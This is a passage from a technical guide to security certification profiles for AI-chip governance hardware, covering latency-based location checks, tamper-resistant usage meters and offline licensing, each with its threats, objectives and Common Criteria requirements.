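A verifier that can't enter a foreign data centre can still send messages to the accelerators inside it and time the replies. The location package in the running example would rely on this method, which works because no signal travels faster than light.

### From a reply time to a distance

Suppose a company declares that an accelerator is in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier has a landmark server in that city. A basic check has four steps:

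1. The landmark server sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The governance block signs the challenge with its identity key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key registered for that accelerator.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new, the holder can't prepare a reply in advance or reuse an old one. The server does all the timing, so the block doesn't need a clock.

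If the round trip takes time T and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most v × T / 2 away, halved because T covers both directions. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. At the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km.

The profile should use the larger figure, since the holder controls part of the route and could replace the fibre with a radio link. Radio travels through air at almost the speed of light. Some stock traders pay for microwave links between exchanges for this reason, and a state could build one too.

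It is also safest for the verifier not to subtract processing time. If the block normally takes 2 ms to sign, subtracting this from the 10 ms gives a fibre limit of 800 km. But an attacker with a copied key could sign on a faster machine in almost no time and use almost all of the 10 ms for travel. That machine could be nearly 1,000 km away, well beyond the calculated limit.

Every millisecond of processing adds 150 km to the distance limit at the speed of light. This hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, which is nearly 1,900 km from Hainan, the closest undisputed part of China, so any reply within 12 ms rules China out. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply there would have to arrive in less than a millisecond, and a slow signature alone could take that long.

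Cryptographers can take the signature out of the timed step. The block chooses a secret random number beforehand. When the server's challenge number arrives, the block combines it with the secret in one very quick operation and replies at once. It signs both numbers afterwards, and the server checks that they match the quick reply. A relay station near the server can't produce that reply because it doesn't know the secret. The block must accept only one challenge for each secret, or the relay could send its own challenge first and work out the secret from the answer.

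A delay check narrows a chip's location to the area where the circles around several landmark servers overlap. That is much vaguer than the map position Apple's Find My gives for a lost phone, though El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the two. A slow reply never proves that a chip is far away, because the holder can delay messages, so a server in Shanghai couldn't show that an accelerator was outside China.

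Congestion on ordinary networks adds delays that vary from moment to moment. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* identifies congestion as a cause of false alarms. The verifier can reduce false alarms by sending a hundred challenges and keeping the fastest reply. Congestion can only make a chip look further away, so one fast reply is enough if nobody had time to move the chip during the test.

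### Why not satellite positioning?

A satellite receiver can give a position to within a few metres, but Transformer reports that the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and that GPS is easy to spoof. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes delay-based checks as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

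The main difficulty is that a satellite receiver passively calculates its position from whatever signals reach its antenna, and the holder owns the building around the antenna. Authenticated signals, which the tachograph's receiver can check, stop an attacker from inventing messages, but not from picking up genuine signals in Kuala Lumpur and rebroadcasting them in Shenzhen. With a delay check, the same relay would delay the reply and make the chip look further away.

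### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also uses delays. Before its release, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The estimate is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its IP address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

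Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes the check as comparing response times with expected ones. If so, the software estimates location, and an estimate is easier to manipulate than a maximum distance. Suppose accelerators in Singapore normally answer a certain server in 40 ms and those in Shenzhen in 30 ms. A holder in Shenzhen could add 10 ms and appear to be in Singapore. Adding delay would not help the holder if the verifier calculated only a maximum distance.

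It also matters which machine measures the latency. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which draws on The Register, reports that the agent collects network latency along with temperature and power readings, and that the chip signs the whole package with its built-in certificate. If the agent measures the latency on the holder's server, a dishonest holder might change the figure before the chip signs it. The landmark server in the running example avoids this problem by measuring the latency itself.

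According to Nvidia's installation instructions, the agent also runs on the older Hopper generation, but without attestation, so nothing proves which chip its reports describe. The restriction seems to come from the software, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s, which are Hopper chips. Nvidia's dashboard also groups machines by physical or cloud location, which is useful for managing a fleet, but the operator declares that location when enrolling them.

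Nvidia introduced the service as opt-in, with an open-source agent. In early November 2026 it was still voluntary except for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Nobody yet knows which chip generations Nvidia's later requirement for foreign cloud companies covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Companies that buy accelerators for their own use can apparently still decline the service.

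### The cost of checking

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how well different methods would support export controls. CSET found that the best two were physical inspections and ping-based verification, its name for delay checks. Ping-based verification was the more cost-effective of the two in a cost-benefit analysis. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine it with a few inspections.

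IAPS expects a software-only scheme for delay checks to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The first estimate would require far fewer servers, or existing ones. Even the highest figure comes to $125 a year for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, which is small compared with the price of an accelerator.

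Inspections are still worth paying for, because they can reveal things that a delay check can't, such as whether a signing key is still inside its accelerator. But inspectors can be deceived, and Exame reports that US prosecutors have accused smugglers of showing them replica servers. An inspector who sent a challenge to each machine in the rack would be more likely to notice a replica, since it has no registered key.

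### Three assets

The location package might list its assets as follows.

| Asset | Properties to maintain | Who relies on them |
|---|---|---|
| The block's identity key | Confidentiality, integrity | The verifier, and a holder whom a copied key could incriminate |
| The location claim | Truth, availability | The verifier, and a holder that wants to prove it has complied |
| Freshness of the claim | Integrity | The verifier |

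Honest holders have a reason to value the second asset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accurate location reports could reduce the burden of export controls by letting owners show that they haven't passed chips to restricted buyers.

The block supplies a signed reply, and the verifier adds the time, the landmark server's position and a record of which key belongs to which accelerator, so an author can't make the block responsible for the truth of the whole claim. The table includes availability, unlike the one in the tachograph's receiver profile.

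### Five ways to hide a diversion

The core of the profile already lists diversion as a threat. The location package adds five threats, each a way to conceal diversion. The package defines each threat by what the attacker achieves and leaves techniques such as microwave links to a supporting document.

**T.Copied_Identity** is the threat that the holder copies a block's identity key and answers challenges from a permitted place while the accelerator runs elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract such keys. They propose recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. A fingerprint would leave no key to steal, but a large fleet may contain more GPUs with similar fingerprints, and the measurement would have to be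 quick enough that nobody could relay it from another country.

In **T.Split_Identity**, the holder separates the part that answers location checks from the compute units whose location matters. In the running example both are on the same die, so registration is the weaker point. A corrupt factory employee could register the key of a discarded die under the serial number of a working accelerator. The holder would then keep the discarded die near the landmark server and ship the accelerator abroad.

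**T.False_Landmark:** an attacker makes a landmark server report a false time or position. A bribed operator might report that every reply took 5 ms. The H100 demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which Transformer describes as a way to save time and money. A verifier that did the same would rely on a cloud company for its servers' locations, and cloud companies are among the largest holders of accelerators.

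**T.Relocation** is the threat that the holder moves an accelerator between checks. According to Exame, prosecutors allege that one network diverted about $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The whole operation might have fallen between two monthly checks. The next check should have produced slow replies or none, but the servers would already have been gone. If a holder moved a chip for two weeks and returned it before the next check, the verifier might never find out.

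In **T.Silence**, the holder prevents a block from answering by switching off the accelerator, cutting off the block's messages or damaging the block. This takes the least skill of the five threats.

### Who has to counter them

| Threat | Objective for the block | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| T.Copied_Identity | O.Identity_Key: make the key inside the block and never release it | OE.Duplicates: the verifier investigates any key that answers from two distant places |
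| T.Split_Identity | O.Binding: keep the block inseparable from its compute units | OE.Enrolment: the chip maker registers keys only from finished, working accelerators, and the verifier audits this |
| T.False_Landmark | None | OE.Landmarks: at least two independent operators run guarded servers at confirmed positions |
| T.Relocation | O.Timed_Reply: answer each new challenge within a fixed time | OE.Schedule: the verifier sends challenges often and at unpredictable times |
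| T.Silence | None | OE.Silence: the verifier sets a limit on silence in advance and acts when a chip exceeds it |

Common Criteria allows the environment alone to counter a threat, so evaluators could accept the two entries without an objective for the block. But they wouldn't test the landmark servers or what the verifier does when it gets no reply. A separate profile for landmark servers could partly fill this gap, as in the tachograph scheme, which has a profile for each of its devices.

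Landmark servers could also check one another. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so if someone secretly moved the Kuala Lumpur server to Shenzhen, it would take at least about 17 ms to answer a server in Singapore. This check would not catch a bribed operator who left the server in place and changed its software. OE.Landmarks therefore calls for two operators, and the verifier would accept a location only if both measured a fast enough reply.

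The profile also needs an objective for the holder, O.Location_Only, which would address the earlier threat T.Excess_Report by limiting each reply to what the location check requires. Critics of the Chip Security Act have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in back door for the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, rejects the comparison. The Clipper Chip's special keys let officials read messages, whereas a location check needs only a key that signs replies. This technical difference is clear enough if the profile states it as a requirement.

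### Does a time limit need an extended component?

Most of these objectives could draw on the second part of the 2022 standard. The following selection is a starting point.

| Objective | Candidate requirements | What they would cover |
|---|---|---|
| O.Identity_Key | FCS_CKM.1, FCS_RNG.1, FPT_PHP.3 | Generating the key from good random numbers and resisting physical attack |
| O.Binding | FPT_PHP.3, naming the block's connection to the compute units | Resisting attempts to separate them |
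| O.Timed_Reply | FIA_API.1, FCS_COP.1 and an extended component | Proving identity, signing, and answering in time |
| O.Location_Only | FDP_IFC.1, FDP_IFF.1 | Letting only the listed information leave the block |

Some components in the catalogue are less useful here than they look. FPT_RPL.1 requires a product to detect replayed messages, but here the landmark server has to recognise an old reply, and that server is outside the target of evaluation. FPT_STM.1 requires reliable time stamps, which the block doesn't need. FRU_PRS.1 gives some tasks priority over others, so it could help the block answer promptly when busy, but it sets no deadline.

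No component in the catalogue seems to set a maximum time for a reply. An author could try to write the limit into FIA_API.1, which has a blank for the method a product uses to prove its identity. Evaluators might accept this, but a limit buried in a description of a method is easy to overlook. An extended component would be clearer. In plain words, it might read:

- The block shall answer a challenge within 0.1 ms of its arrival at the block's external interface.
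- The block shall choose a new secret random number for each challenge and accept only one challenge for that number.
- After answering, the block shall sign the challenge and the secret number with its identity key.

The first rule is needed to make the check useful. If the profile left the processing time blank, a vendor could write 50 ms, which would add 7,500 km to the distance limit. A delay of 0.1 ms adds only 15 km. The laboratory could measure this delay directly at the interface, including when the compute units are under heavy load. The rule isn't needed to stop a dishonest holder from appearing closer, because a slow block only makes the holder's accelerator look further away.

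The second and third rules do protect against cheating, and the evaluators would have to attack them as well as test them. For example, they might interrupt the power between the quick reply and the signature to see whether the block accepts another challenge for the same secret number.

### From a signed reply to a country

Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 accelerators that a company has declared to be in Kuala Lumpur. The fastest reply takes at most 10 ms for 950 of them and 25 ms for another 30, and the remaining 20 never reply.

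For the 950, a certified block gives good evidence that each registered key answered within that time. Each key was therefore within 1,500 km of the landmark server, provided the server's time and position were right. If the keys are also still in their accelerators, none of the 950 was in mainland China. They could have been outside Malaysia, since Bangkok, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are all within that distance. An export licence that allowed only Malaysia would require more landmark servers and faster replies, and near a land border even those might not show which country an accelerator was in.

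A reply time of 25 ms shows only that an accelerator is within 3,750 km, a range that includes Shenzhen. The 30 slow accelerators may be there, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a poor connection. The verifier could ask the company to fix the connection and then repeat the check. An honest company should be able to comply, though it might resent the work. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that location rules would make legitimate firms spend time and money on false positives while doing little to disrupt smugglers.

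The 20 silent accelerators are harder to deal with. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Silence can be a sign of tampering, but accelerators also fall silent when they fail or are in storage. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines verification as getting information that shows, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls, and silence alone doesn't show that.

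The verifier could require the company to return failed accelerators or keep them for inspection. Checking them would be a good use of the small number of inspections that CSET recommends. A failed chip can't sign a challenge, so inspectors would need another way to identify it, such as a hard-to-copy mark on the die. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require a kill switch, so the main penalties would be fines and a refusal to sell the company more chips.

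The verifier also has to decide how many unresponsive chips to tolerate. If it treats every unresponsive chip as smuggled, it will accuse honest companies whose hardware has failed. If it allows up to 2% of a fleet to be unresponsive, a smuggler can take 20 chips from every thousand, or 2,000 from every 100,000. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that one network sent about four times that many to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

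## What a profile for usage metering would state

A verifier that knows roughly where an accelerator is may also want to know how much work it has done. A metering package must first define the unit of measurement, because the unit determines which circuits need protection and how much the holder has to disclose.

### Four things a meter could count

Operations are the multiplications and additions that a chip performs, and some laws already use them as a measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers that can have fractional parts. Ansari points out that regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report. The total shows how much work a chip did, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. Monthly totals expose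 little about the holder's business, though hourly totals would show when a training run started, stalled and finished.

Active hours are easier to count, and cloud companies already record them for billing, but they give only an upper limit on the work done. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days without a pause. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the limit would be two and a half times the work they actually did. Reporting only hours does let the holder keep private how efficiently its software uses the chips.

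A meter could instead count the data that moves between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange results constantly, while chips that answer users send much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to prevent large training runs. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else, enough for a model's text output but not for training. A meter on the slow connection could check that traffic stays within the limit, but it wouldn't measure the work done inside the group. Detailed readings from the fast links might also show how the holder divides a model among its chips.

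Workload records give the verifier the most information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a method in which the hardware takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each, a short code that changes if the contents change. At an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditor can then establish what the chip was computing, but also sees the model. Rival states could rerun part of the work in a data centre that both trusted, although Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that one would be hard to create.

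The running example counts operations, since legal thresholds use them and a monthly total gives away little.

### What current accelerators already count

DCGM, Nvidia's management software for data centres, reports how busy each part of a chip is. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists, among other measures, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic, are active. These figures come from hardware performance counters, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. The software samples them once a second by default, and Nvidia allows at most ten samples a second.

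To convert a share of active cycles into a number of operations, a verifier would need the clock speed and the number of operations per cycle, which depends on the number format. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 also has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that these counters are meant to help programmers find faults and improve performance, so users can reset them. DCGM can also keep accounts for each program, but Nvidia's *Field Identifiers* explains how the server's administrator can switch this on, and in a data centre that administrator works for the holder.

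Ansari compares three designs for a governance meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest and least secure. A guarantee processor in a FlexHEG enclosure would be easier to protect but a single point of failure. The third design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block allows only a set amount of work, so this design is closer to licensing. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosure where the verifier needs more assurance.

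None of these designs is ready. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The counters in the running example would be new circuits with no reset command.

### The size of the counter and the size of the error

The profile should require that the usage counter never overflow during the chip's service life, and leave the counter's width to the vendor. A 64-bit counter holds values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so if it counts single operations at 10¹⁵ per second, it overflows and restarts from zero after about 5.1 hours. A verifier that read it once a day couldn't tell how many times it had restarted, so the holder could under-report usage without attacking anything. Counting in millions of operations would make the same 64 bits last about 585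 years, and an 80-bit counter of single operations would last about 38 years.

Accuracy matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 chips run at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

If all the work went into one model, it would exceed the AI Act's threshold, but meters with a 5% undercount would report about 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The missing 5.2 × 10²³ operations equal a month's work by 500 of the chips. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the same error would hide an entire run of 10²⁵ operations every month.

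The profile should limit a meter's error on every workload, not just its average error. Random errors largely cancel out across a fleet, but a holder could look for a type of work that every meter undercounts and design its training around that work. An illustrative claim might read: "For any workload lasting at least ten minutes, the recorded total shall be within 0.1% of the operations that the compute units completed." Under that limit, a holder with 10,000 chips could hide at most the work of ten.

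Evaluators can test this claim with work of a known size. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. Repeating this a million times takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations and about 33 minutes at full speed, and the meter should record between 1.998 × 10¹⁸ and 2.002 × 10¹⁸. Nvidia already supplies a program that generates controlled loads for checking its metrics. The evaluators would then try other number formats, thousands of very short jobs and an overheated chip, looking for a case where the meter's error exceeds the limit.

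### The German cash register

Restaurant owners can pay less tax by leaving some meals out of the till's records, so Germany requires electronic tills to have a certified security system. BSI's *Common Criteria Protection Profile Security Module Application for Electronic Record-keeping Systems (SMAERS)* (2026) covers the software that numbers the transactions and assembles the log.

When a waiter opens a bill, the software adds one to the last transaction number. A separately certified cryptographic component then adds the time, a running count of its signatures, and a signature. A tax inspector later checks the signatures and looks for gaps in both sequences. If the owner deletes bill 4,017, the inspector sees that bill 4,018 follows 4,016.

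BSI treats the taxpayer as a possible attacker. The software must not let anyone manage how it generates transaction numbers, and any administrator must be independent of the taxpayer. A governance profile could adopt both rules, since the holder's administrators may want a lower usage count.

The profile is weaker against transactions that never reach the software. BSI lists this threat as T.EvadTD but relies mainly on the environment to counter it, requiring the taxpayer to use a till that passes on every transaction. BSI adds in a note that the software doesn't protect against a taxpayer who fails to use the till. If the owner takes €40 in cash without opening a bill, the numbers continue without a gap. BSI also assumes that the taxpayer's premises protect the connection between the till and the software, even though the taxpayer may be the attacker.

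An accelerator's meter can keep a more complete record than a till, which misses any sale that nobody enters. The chip designer can place counters on every circuit that does arithmetic and include the wiring in the evaluation.

The two devices also need to handle failure differently. If the till's software fails a self-test or loses contact with the cryptographic component, it rejects new transactions until it recovers. A meter that rejected new readings while the compute units kept working would help the holder by leaving that use unrecorded. Marking the total as incomplete would be safer, because the verifier could then assume the chip had run at full speed since the last good reading. The holder would then have a reason to keep the meter working.

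### What to protect, and from what

The main asset is the usage count, which needs integrity and must survive a loss of power. It doesn't have to be secret from the holder, who already knows what the chip has done. The count's link to the chip's identity and to a period is also an asset, because a correct count is useless if the holder can attribute it to another chip or month. The reporting key needs the same secrecy as the key that answers location checks. To protect the holder, the profile should also list the details of the work as an asset that the block must keep confidential.

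The profile would list the threats to the count in order, from the compute units to the verifier. In T.Bypass, the holder gets the chip to do arithmetic that no counter records. The holder might rewire a compute unit, or re-enable one that the chip maker had disabled because of a defect.

T.Misclassified is the threat that the counters detect the work but record it as something else. If the meter counted only floating-point operations, the holder could keep part of the training out of the count by using integer arithmetic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. A meter that counts all arithmetic doesn't need to recognise AI, but a single total counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Separate totals would be more informative, but would reveal more about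 the holder's methods to the verifier.

T.Rollback is the threat that the holder restores an old total from the memory chip on the board. The verifier would notice a total lower than the last one reported, so more frequent reports would limit how much work this could hide. But they would also reveal more about the holder's business, so it is better to require the "freshness" protection in Eurosmart's external memory packages.

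T.Power_Loss exploits a limitation of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power but is slow to write and wears out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. If the holder disabled the capacitor and cut the power every 59 minutes, the saved total might never rise. The chip could instead add an hour's work at full speed to the total each time it starts. Honest holders with an unreliable power supply would then appear to have done more work than they did, so the report should list these additions separately.

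T.Altered_Clock matters if the block dates its own reports. A slow clock could make six weeks' work look like a month's, and a fast one could spread a month's work over six weeks in the reports, keeping it below a monthly limit. The running example avoids this because the verifier does the timing, as in a location check. The verifier sends a new random number on 1 June and another on 1 July, and the block signs each one together with its current total. The difference between the two totals is the work done between the readings. A meter of active hours would still need a clock that the holder can't slow down.

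In T.Withheld_Report, the holder stops a report from reaching the verifier. A running total limits what the holder gains by withholding one, because the next report includes all the earlier work. If no further report arrives, the verifier can only calculate the most the chip could have done, about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days.

### Objectives and candidate requirements

| Threat | Objective for the product | Objective for the environment | Candidate requirements |
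|---|---|---|---|
| T.Bypass | O.Complete_Count: count all arithmetic in the compute units | OE.Power_Check: the verifier compares totals with the site's electricity use | Extended component, FPT_PHP.3 |
| T.Misclassified | O.Count_Rule: count what the circuits do, whatever the software calls it | None | Extended component |
| T.Rollback | O.No_Decrease: never accept an older total | OE.Compare: the verifier investigates any total that falls | FMT_MTD.1, FDP_SDI.2 and the freshness requirements |
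| T.Power_Loss | O.Restart: restore the total, or round it up | None | FPT_FLS.1, FPT_TST.1 |
| T.Altered_Clock | O.Reading: sign the total with the verifier's new number | OE.Timing: the verifier records when it sent the number and received the reply | FCS_COP.1 |
| T.Withheld_Report | O.Running_Total: include all earlier work in each report | OE.Missing_Report: the verifier assumes full speed until a report arrives | Extended component |

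FMT_MTD.1 restricts who may change the product's security data, and the profile would fill in its blanks so that nobody can lower the usage total. FPT_TST.1 requires self-tests. BSI's profile for the till uses both, along with FPT_FLS.1.

The catalogue's component for recording events, FAU_GEN.1, is less suitable. It creates a dated record of each event, which works for restaurant bills but not for 10¹⁵ operations a second. An extended component for metering might contain these rules:

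- The product shall add every multiplication and addition that the compute units complete to a running total.
- The total shall stay within 0.1% of the true number for any workload lasting at least ten minutes, apart from additions after a loss of power, which the product shall report separately.
- The total shall not overflow within ten years of continuous work at full speed.

### From one chip to a training run

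The certificate would cover one type of accelerator, and each meter would report the work of one chip. But a rule about a training run concerns thousands of chips together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that each accelerator, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Limits on individual chips have the same weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

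The verifier therefore has to calculate the total, and the profile should make this an objective for the environment. If one chip's running total is 3, 5 and then 9 units at the end of three successive months, it has done 9 units of work, but a verifier who mistakenly added the readings would get 17. If a cloud company and its customer both report the work of a rented chip, the verifier also has to count that work only once.

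Totals for individual models are harder to determine, because the verifier needs a record of which work contributed to which model, and a meter of operations doesn't provide one. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a base model and then trains two different versions of it, spending another 3 × 10²⁴ on each. Each finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the AI Act's threshold, but the chips performed only 1.4 × 10²⁵ in total. Adding the two models' totals would count the base twice and give 2.2 × 10²⁵. A verifier who looked only at the later training would see two small runs and miss that both models had passed the threshold.

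Scher and Thiergart describe a way to rule out a forbidden run without identifying every run. The data centre's operator declares what its chips did, the verifier checks what it can, and the operator argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms that 6.5 million were used to answer users, the other 700,000 could have provided at most 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold. However, a developer could save its progress and reach the threshold after four such months, so the verifier has to carry the unexplained hours forward.

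This calculation also depends on knowing about every chip. If a developer adds 500 unregistered accelerators to a registered fleet of 10,000, it can hide as much work as a 5% undercount would, even if every certified meter is exact. The site's electricity use might reveal the extra machines. But Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-positive rates for this method.

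Encrypted links between chips could give the verifier better evidence of which chips worked together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a protocol in which each device requests permission from an outside body to send data to a list of other devices, and only those devices receive the key to read it. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. The running example's block doesn't handle this traffic, so its vendor would have to extend the target of evaluation to include the links. Even then, a few compromised chips could secretly pass training results between clusters that appeared to be separate, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

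## What a profile for licensing would state

Location checks and usage meters produce evidence that someone has to act on. An operating licence can take effect without anyone acting, because a chip that receives no new permission slows down or stops. Petrie (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in an unknown building with no internet connection. Licensing avoids this problem because a chip hidden this way can't receive its next permission either.

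### From request to expiry

In the running example, a licence might work as follows:

1. The governance block generates a new random number, adds its firmware version and signs both with its identity key.
2. The holder's server passes this request to the issuer.
3. The issuer looks up the chip in its register and decides whether to renew, perhaps only if the chip has recently passed a location check. If so, it signs a licence containing the random number and an allowance.
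4. The block checks the licence with the issuer's public key, confirms that the random number is its own and loads the allowance.
5. The compute units run while the block counts the allowance down. If it reaches zero before another licence arrives, the block slows or stops them.

The holder can delay or delete these messages but can't alter them without invalidating a signature. They are short enough to send by e-mail or carry on a memory stick, so a data centre without an internet connection could take part. Researchers call the method offline licensing.

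The allowance can be an amount of time or of use. An expiry date needs a clock that the holder can't stop, which the block lacks, but a limit on use needs only a counter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Its sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The running example already counts operations, so its licence could allow as many as the chip can perform in seven days at full speed.

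*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set the allowances. In an emergency, that authority could halt large training runs on chips already sold by refusing to renew any licences.

### Petrie's two designs

The 2024 design adds licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip stores one or more licences, each with a device number, a licence number, an allowance and a regulator's signature. When the chip starts up or uses up an allowance, the firmware looks for a licence with the right device number and a higher licence number than any it has used. It records the new licence number before the chip does any work. If it finds no suitable licence, the chip returns an error and does not compute.

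This design relies on the record of used numbers to prevent reuse, so the holder must not be able to erase it. Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would allow a new licence only every 18 days over five years, and weekly licences would need about 260. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes fresh requests like the one in the running example.

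The main advantage of the firmware design is that it could be developed quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has the necessary security features, although outsiders can't see how much protected memory is free. Chip holders would have to install the update. Petrie suggested tying warranty coverage or easier approval of future purchases to installation, but neither incentive would matter much to a smuggler.

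The 2025 design builds thousands of small security blocks into a new chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and controls a small but essential circuit, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero the circuit stops working, and the chip's results become useless. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

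To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. That makes attacks with an ion beam much harder, but gives little protection against a flaw that all the blocks share. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but says no working prototypes exist yet.

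| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it could cover | Existing chips with suitable security features | New chips only |
| Protection against reuse | A record of used licence numbers | A new random number for each licence |
| What the chip counts | Clock cycles | Operations in each controlled circuit |
| After a power cut | The chip loses its allowance but can start another stored licence | Every block needs a new licence |
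| Main weakness | One check and one way of halting the chip | A flaw common to all the blocks |

The embedded blocks would make a Common Criteria evaluation much larger. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path through the chip, so the target of evaluation would have to include the compute units. The running example has one block and one switch. This makes it cheaper for a laboratory to examine, but an attacker can bypass it with fewer changes.

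The main version of the 2025 design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has nothing to extract. But a random number alone doesn't show which chip produced it. A holder could submit numbers from smuggled chips as if they came from declared ones, and the issuer would unknowingly license the smuggled chips. The running example prevents this by signing its requests with an identity key, but it must then keep that key secret.

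### Assets, threats and requirements

The remaining allowance and the issuer's public key inside the chip are assets that need integrity. An attacker who replaced that key could sign licences with a key of their own. The issuer's private key needs secrecy but is outside the target of evaluation. The profile should also list the holder's assets, which are continued operation while a licence is valid and the work in progress when it runs out.

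| Threat | What the attacker does | Objective for the product | Candidate requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| T.Forged_Licence | Makes a licence without the issuer's key, or replaces the public key in the chip | O.Genuine_Licence: accept only licences that match unchangeable issuer keys | FCS_COP.1, FPT_PHP.3 |
| T.Reused_Licence | Loads one licence twice | O.One_Use: accept one licence for each random number | FPT_RPL.1, FCS_RNG.1 |
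| T.Moved_Licence | Gets a licence for a declared chip and uses it on a smuggled one | O.Signed_Request: sign each request with the chip's own key | FIA_API.1, FCS_COP.1 |
| T.Skipped_Check | Disrupts the licence check or cuts the connection to the switch | O.Default_Off: keep the compute units off unless the block permits work | FPT_PHP.3, extended component |
| T.Stopped_Clock | Slows the countdown while the chip works at full speed | O.Tied_Count: reduce the allowance with the work itself | FRU_RSA.1 or an extended component |
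| T.Old_Firmware | Installs an earlier version with a known flaw | O.Minimum_Version: never run firmware below a stored version number | Secure update package of the secure subsystem profile |
| T.Issuer_Key | Steals an issuer's signing key | O.Several_Signatures: require more than one issuer to sign | Extended component |
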